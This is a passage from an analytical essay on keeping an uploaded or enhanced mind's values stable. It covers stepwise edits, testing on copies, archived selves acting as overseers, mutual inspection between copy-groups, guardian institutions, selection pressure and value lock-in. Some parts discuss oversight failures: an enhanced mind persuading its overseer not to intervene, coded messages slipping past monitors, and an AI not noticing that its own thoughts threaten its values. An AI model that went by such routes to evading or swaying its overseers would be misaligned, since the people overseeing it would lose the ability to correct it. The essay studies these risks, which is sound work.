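If the doctor does want to improve herself, she can make one change at a time and see what it does before making the next. This helps most with side effects from combined changes. Bostrom (2004) warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that enhancing several capacities, or adding new ones, could have joint effects that nobody can fully predict. Ten enhancements made at once include 45 pairs that might interact. If she makes them one at a time and a problem appears, she will at least know which change came just before it.

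A fast upload can wait between edits without using much calendar time. If it runs a thousand times faster than a brain, it can gain a year of experience after each of a hundred edits in about five weeks. But its rivals may be just as fast, in which case they would also experience those five weeks as a century.

She would presumably start with changes far removed from her motives. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that an emulation could safely write software tools that work for reasons it understands. She might change her memory and speed next, and anything close to her concern for patients last. But to choose this order, she would have to know which parts of her brain support which motives, and she may be hoping the enhancements will make her clever enough to find that out.

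Going slowly also doesn't prevent a slide like Gandhi's, in which every step is small and welcome. *Value drift threat models* suggests that the first AI to have really dangerous thoughts probably wouldn't notice that those thoughts put its values at risk unless someone had trained it to. The first enhanced upload would have the same problem, because no one could have trained it to recognize the danger in thoughts that were new to everyone.

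### Rehearsing on copies

Shulman describes how a team could test changes on thousands or millions of uploaded copies, giving them different kinds of training or altering their software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic differences. The team would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman expects most of the software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

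The doctor could use the same method to see whether an enhancement preserves her concern for patients. A copy running a thousand times faster than a brain could live with the enhancement for two centuries in about ten weeks, so the trial might reveal slow drift as well as sudden damage. But the copy would have no real power during the test, as she might afterwards, and it may stay kind only because nothing tempts it to be otherwise.

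Trying many edits also produces many false successes. Suppose that ten of a thousand possible edits would make her cleverer and leave her concern intact, and that a test passes all ten along with 5 per cent of the rest. About sixty edits would pass, but only one in six would be safe. A second test of the same quality would raise that to four in five, provided it didn't share the first test's weaknesses. Two tests that rely on asking the copy how it feels would share most of those weaknesses.

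The copies would remember being the doctor, and if they are conscious, she would be making some of them ill and then killing them. Someone who uploaded to relieve suffering might not be willing to do that, and willingness to do it might be a reason not to upload a person.

### Keeping an earlier self

A copy saved on the day of the scan can replace an upload that has gone wrong, or be woken to judge it. Bostrom suggests the second use in a footnote about what he calls safety pacts. In such a pact, before changing herself, a person gives agents she trusts the power to reverse the change if they believe she would not have approved of it. An upload could appoint its own copy as overseer, with authority to undo the changes within a set interval.

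A pact that lets an overseer restore the original mind is the best safeguard against one final goal replacing another, because the changed mind would no longer want to reverse the change itself. But a pact that expires after ten years won't help if an aim fades over three centuries. The overseer would also have to judge a mind much cleverer than her own, which might persuade her not to intervene. If she did restore the original, the later self would lose everything it had learned and everyone it had met, and might reasonably regard this as being killed.

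An archive can also be stolen. In his *Extropy* article, Hanson warns that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves in hidden corners. He thought fear of this might lead uploads to prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if anyone breaks in.

### Copies that check one another

In 2010 Shulman worked out what could happen if whole organisations regularly returned to a saved state. He called a group of related uploads a superorganism if its members were willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Billions of copies could staff a civil service, a police force and an army and keep the same desires, because fresh copies from the saved state would keep replacing the old ones.

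Two such groups could also police each other. Suppose two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person, agree to ban a dangerous technology. They place a joint team inside a program whose code anyone can inspect. The team watches and tests everyone on both sides, and each member has an independent way to alert the outside world. Messages leaving the program are short and public, so that nobody can hide a code in them. The members often return to their saved states, so neither side needs to fear that the other's inspectors will use what they learn to plan an attack.

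Checks between different people are much more reliable than checks between copies of one person. If a doctor would overlook a certain fault one time in five, a hundred copies of her will tend to overlook it on the same occasions. If three unrelated people each miss it one time in five and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time.

The arrangement protects well against drift, but it gives enormous power to whoever chooses the saved state and briefs each new copy, since the copies remember nothing. It could also make war more likely. In Shulman's example, either of two powers could destroy the other in a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own people in the retaliation. Ordinary individuals would find that appalling, but a superorganism could replace the lost copies afterwards, so its members would see the losses as no worse than an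 ordinary day's deletions.

### Rising together, and choosing who goes first

If one upload improves itself faster than the rest, it may soon have power over them. Upgrading everyone at the same pace is meant to prevent this. In 1999 Yudkowsky offered to start den Otter's whole group at the same time and walk away, or to be uploaded himself, stay at his original level and make sure the others advanced together. Den Otter thought people might avoid many of the risks by gradually adding hardware to their brains until the biological parts became redundant. He wanted tests on animals first, up to chimpanzees.

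Members of a group can remain equal in power while their desires change. If the same enhancement weakens everyone's compassion at the same rate, they will see nothing wrong when they compare themselves with one another.

The group will do better if it starts with kind people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that some very smart people are very altruistic and that humans seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* was less hopeful, having met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The commenter also feared sincere believers who want to control everyone else's behaviour, and such people might well pass a test for altruism.

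The post's author replied that more than ten people should upload, so that the decent ones could restrain the others. If each of ten candidates independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that most are. Uploading ten people is therefore much safer than uploading one if a majority can restrain a minority, but much more dangerous if a single upload can outgrow the other nine. So selection works well only if the uploads also gain power at the same pace.

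Someone also has to choose who is uploaded first. The post's author suggested selecting people for their skill in philosophy, but another commenter warned that this would favour atheists and that many people would object. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argues that when only a few people have access to a technology that empowers its users, a bad minority may capture it, or the few may start to behave badly because they have it. ("HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" for existential risk.) He argues that if everyone has access, the moral majority also grows stronger and can keep restraining the rest. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he calls restricted access largely infeasible and ethically very fraught.

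### Kindness before cleverness

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement is dangerous unless people also become morally better. They reasoned that harming people is easier than helping them, and that faster scientific progress would give more people the means to cause mass destruction, so even a tiny malevolent minority could cause a catastrophe. They believed that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis, so drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them.

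Engineers could apply this to the doctor by strengthening her compassion before raising her intelligence. If each later stage removed 1 per cent of her remaining compassion, it would fall to half its original strength after about 69 stages. If engineers first doubled it, that would take about 138 stages.

John Harris, a philosopher who favours enhancement, replied in 2011 that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, which he called, after Milton, the freedom to fall. A treatment that made wrongdoing unthinkable would take that freedom away. He also thought that moral behaviour depends in large part on reasoning. Racism, for example, rests partly on false beliefs that education can correct, so making people cleverer may be one of the better ways to make them good. He added that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay the science we need against disease and disaster. Persson and Savulescu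 answered that the kindest people alive are no less free than the rest of us, so becoming like them should not take away anyone's freedom.

They seem right about someone who asks for the treatment. A doctor who wants to be kinder, and becomes so, has the will she wanted. Harris's point about reasoning is harder to answer, because a more compassionate person may still direct her compassion at the wrong people. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported that men who inhaled oxytocin, a hormone associated with trust, cooperated more with their own group but not with a rival one. Other researchers have since failed to repeat many findings about inhaled oxytocin. Starting with moral enhancement also means that her engineers would make the most delicate edit, the one to her final goals, when they understood her brain least.

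### A guardian that stays behind

Finally, the doctor could give a record of what she meant by curing disease to someone or something that isn't going to change, such as a hospital board, a court, an unenhanced colleague or an AI, which could stop her if she departed from it. This is useful against shifts of meaning, which the upload may be unable to notice in herself.

In 2012, Savulescu and Persson imagined an extreme safeguard called the "God Machine", which monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone forms the intention to commit a serious wrong, such as murder, by changing that person's mind. It would be easier to build for uploads than for biological people, because a computer can record every state of an upload.

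A human board would replace all its members perhaps a hundred times in a thousand years, and its idea of the aim could drift as easily as hers. It would also understand her less with every enhancement. An AI might keep up, but it would need stable aims and good judgement, and a hospital that already had such an AI could ask it to do the medical research instead. The problem is worse for people who want uploads in order to make AI safe, because they would need a safe AI to oversee the upload and don't know how to build one.

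### What competition does to careful people

Careful uploads may have to give up their safeguards to stay competitive. Shulman points out that if an alteration makes uploads more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* compared an organisation that uses only faithful uploads with one that gives its minds a working memory of a million items, where humans have about seven, lets them divide and recombine, and doesn't mind if the result is no longer human. It is hard to see why the first would win. The post's author hoped for regulation, or for early uploads to find a way of improving themselves with almost no loss of speed.

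Even if every safeguard works and nobody's desires ever change, unequal copying can still shift the mix of desires in a population, and it can do so even when nobody refuses to copy. Imagine that 1 per cent of uploads like being copied and increase by 10 per cent in each period, while the rest are reluctant and increase by 5 per cent. After n periods, the ratio of keen copiers to reluctant ones is

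(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ⁿ.

This reaches 1 when n = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05), or about 99 periods.

| Periods | Keen copiers' share of the population | Number of reluctant copiers, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 9% | 11 times |
| 99 | 50% | 125 times |
| 150 | 92% | 1,500 times |
| 200 | 99% | 17,000 times |

If a period is a month, the keen copiers become the majority in a little over eight years. The reluctant ones thrive throughout and may not notice anything wrong. Bostrom counts this as one of two ways to be outcompeted. In the other, the losers run out of resources and die. He thinks the milder way would still be a disaster if the winners had no use for anything worthwhile, because they would take up space, energy and matter that others could have used better.

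### Hanson's lawyer

Hanson's *Extropy* article explains why some uploads would copy themselves so many times. In its example, an uploaded contract lawyer has no preference about having copies. When an investor offers to pay for one, she agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. She has the same reason to agree to more copies as long as wages stay above the least she would accept. Wages for contract lawyers therefore fall to the lowest level that any capable upload will work for. Most other contract lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those who remain are copies of her.

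Her values are now the profession's values, although she has not persuaded anybody. Hanson expected the same to happen in one trade after another, until the dominant values were those of the few early uploads most willing to work for low pay and to value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people to lend to.

A safeguard that keeps each upload's desires exactly as they were lets selection change the population's desires faster. Geneticists estimate how far a trait will shift in one generation by multiplying how far the selected parents differ from the average by the trait's heritability. If the parents are one standard deviation keener on work than average and the heritability is 0.4, their children will be 0.4 standard deviations keener on average. Copies inherit everything, so they will be a full standard deviation keener.

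Hanson expected uploads reluctant to copy themselves to lose out, and reckless copiers to grow numerous for a while and then go broke. The winners would be lineages that earned the best long-term return on their investments, including new copies and leisure, and gave up anything that didn't pay for itself. The desire for children would probably be among the hardest to change, but children would be a poor investment when one could copy a trained adult.

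In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson assumes that engineers can copy brains but can't yet redesign them, so he bases his predictions on the range of people who already exist. He predicts that most uploads, or "ems", will be copies of fewer than about a thousand humans. They will work most of their waking hours, typically at about a thousand times human speed, and many will be short-lived copies who do one task and then end or retire. He expects ems to be more like people in farming societies than people in rich modern ones, with more respect for work and tradition, and this could happen without any individual changing.

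The prediction depends on wages staying near subsistence and on uploads remaining useful. The second assumption looks doubtful now that AI is far ahead of brain emulation. But the selection argument applies to any minds that copy themselves at different rates, whether or not they are based on human brains.

### Two scenarios of Bostrom's

Bostrom describes two worlds that such selection might produce. In the first, uploads start to outsource their abilities. They rent a module that is better at arithmetic than they are, and a certified module that can read their goals and manage their affairs to suit them. Thinking for oneself becomes a hobby, like knitting one's own cardigans, and those who prefer it lose ground to those who don't. In the end there may be a rich and very intelligent economy with nobody conscious in it. The doctor's goal of curing disease could survive there indefinitely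 as an entry that some module consults, even though the doctor who wanted it no longer existed.

In the second world the workers are still conscious but do nothing except work. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but we can't assume that they will always be useful in this way. One reply is that play and art signal fitness, like a peacock's tail, and that advanced minds will still need to signal. Bostrom answers that uploads wouldn't reproduce sexually, and that an auditor who can inspect a mind directly gives better evidence of its qualities than a poem does. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident of something better than these two worlds, not that either is likely.

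### Taxes, bans and a single authority

The first of two remedies Bostrom considers is to prevent the wrong kinds of mind from arising. Error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but new kinds of mind also come from learning, growing up and combining modules. Some people alive now would happily copy themselves without limit, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

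Even safeguards that rarely failed would not stop keen copiers from spreading. Suppose the population starts with no keen copiers, and one reluctant upload in 10,000 becomes keen each period. With the same growth rates as before, keen copiers make up half the population after about 133 periods. By then, any particular reluctant upload would have had only about a 1.3 per cent chance of changing. Safeguards that worked for nearly every individual would have delayed the outcome by 34 periods.

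The other remedy is to change what is profitable. Hanson thought politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies than to ban them, and to give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities we value. In the copying example, a tax that cut the keen copiers' growth from 10 to 6 per cent would delay the halfway point until about period 485. To prevent it altogether, the tax would have to cut their growth to 5 per cent.

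But a country that taxes its most productive minds will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, so selection starts again among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced. Stable desires would help to create one. If mind-scanning let people prove that they had committed themselves to an alliance forever, even less efficient minds might bargain for a permanent place on the winning side.

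A doctor who uploads only to go on living has less to fear from competition. Hanson points out that people who refuse to copy themselves could own shares in the growing economy, live more or less for ever and leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". But someone who hopes that the world will keep caring about the sick needs the taxes.

### Safeguards that work too well

Shulman's copies could permanently enforce either a liberal constitution or what he calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill uses the term "value lock-in" for events that fix one set of values for a very long time. If the slave owners of 1700 had had archives, guardians and perfect copying, their opinions about slavery might still be in force. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI would make such permanence technically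 possible, because institutions could store their founding values without error and consult them for millions of years.

Almost every safeguard described above becomes more dangerous in this respect as it becomes more reliable. The saved doctor who vetoes whatever she wouldn't have approved of will also veto moral progress, because she can't yet recognize it as progress. Bostrom says that preventing every unwanted variant might require a "fossilized" society that banned enhancement, personal experiment and social reform. He thinks a singleton could avoid this by allowing novelty and stepping in only if something turned malignant. He also concedes that a singleton raises the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime, and such a regime could use the same power to step in.

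One compromise is to let guardians delay a change but not forbid it. If the saved doctor could make her later self wait fifty years of experience before acting on a new final goal, passing moods and many engineering faults would come to light, and a real improvement would be delayed but not lost. This protects against haste but not against a lasting change, because a mind that had permanently stopped caring about patients would wait out the delay and then act on its new goal.

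### Plans from 2024 to 2026

Most recent plans for enhancement come from people who fear artificial intelligence and want better minds to work on the "alignment problem", which is how to get AI to pursue the aims its makers intend. Yudkowsky is now one of these people, though in 1999 he thought it very risky for humans to upgrade their own minds. He and Soares write in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not, because the cleverest people have the same basic social motives as everybody else.

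Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much less enhancement than the early writers imagined. Their researchers would be one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann, clever enough to notice when they are fooling themselves, and would not have to stay sane while growing into superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems of trust to be manageable if the researchers start out visibly altruistic, enhancement is slow, and the institution is well designed. They call it reasonable to worry about a power grab. Because the work might take decades, they want governments to shut down the race towards superintelligent AI first. No government has done so.

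This sensibly makes the plan less demanding, because keeping one's motives through a modest increase in intelligence is far easier than through a hundred upgrades. The claim that the brightest people share our motives fits the Scottish data on intelligence and character, but neither can show how a treatment would affect one adult's motives.

In his survey, Benson-Tilsen sets a higher goal of producing many people whose mental ability is seven standard deviations above average. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion would be that able, and only about 117 billion people have ever lived. He compares methods including brain emulation, gene editing in adults, transplanted neurons, and implants that link distant parts of a brain or two people's brains. He estimates that gene editing in adults could add at most two or three standard deviations, because much of the brain's development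 is already over. He prefers to choose or edit the genes of embryos, who would still have human brains that develop through a human childhood.

That choice changes the problem of stability. An embryo has no desires that could drift during the enhancement, but it hasn't promised anything either. The children can't consent, as he acknowledges, and may grow up to want something else. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he lists possible harms without endorsing them all, he notes that very clever people may be drawn to technical, solitary, puzzle-like work, and that AI companies pay well. A generation of kind and gifted people could then speed up the research he wants stopped, even if their intentions stayed good.

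*Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that a faster emulation of a person proves that a more intelligent mind can share a less intelligent one's aims, and its author suspects that nothing else will work. Nobody can yet scan a brain well enough to emulate it, so the paper proposes training a program to predict what a person will do, at first with fresh recordings from the person's brain and then with increasingly outdated ones, until the program is in effect an emulation.

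The post makes a weak and a strong claim about whether such an emulation would serve its original. The weak claim, of which the author is confident, is that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would not want that person harmed. The strong claim, which the author thinks is approximately true of some people, is that an emulation could act almost perfectly on its original's wishes. But an emulation would tend to drift from its original, and would have to keep studying that person just to remember what the person wanted. The author suspects that in most cases strong loyalty eventually decays into the weak form, or worse.

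A commenter objected that their own values had changed in ten years, so a much faster copy would diverge quickly. The author answered that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter thought this was mostly because we judge our past by our current values, and guessed that only about a tenth of the endorsement reflected anything our earlier selves would have agreed to. The commenter supposed that a child of four or five would want the adult's money spent on sweets and toys. The author replied that they had wanted to play with swords at that age and still wanted to.

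In another exchange, the author doubted that even one person's values always settle into a single stable state, and guessed that it depends on the person's surroundings. If so, two faithful copies of the doctor could reflect for a century in different places and settle on different aims, or never settle at all. An archive would preserve her starting point, but the hospital could not use it to determine which copy had stayed true to it.

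The author's most modest suggestion, which hardly requires stable desires, is an emulation that runs for only twenty seconds. It could predict which steps in their reasoning a person is about to regret, and warn them in time to stop.
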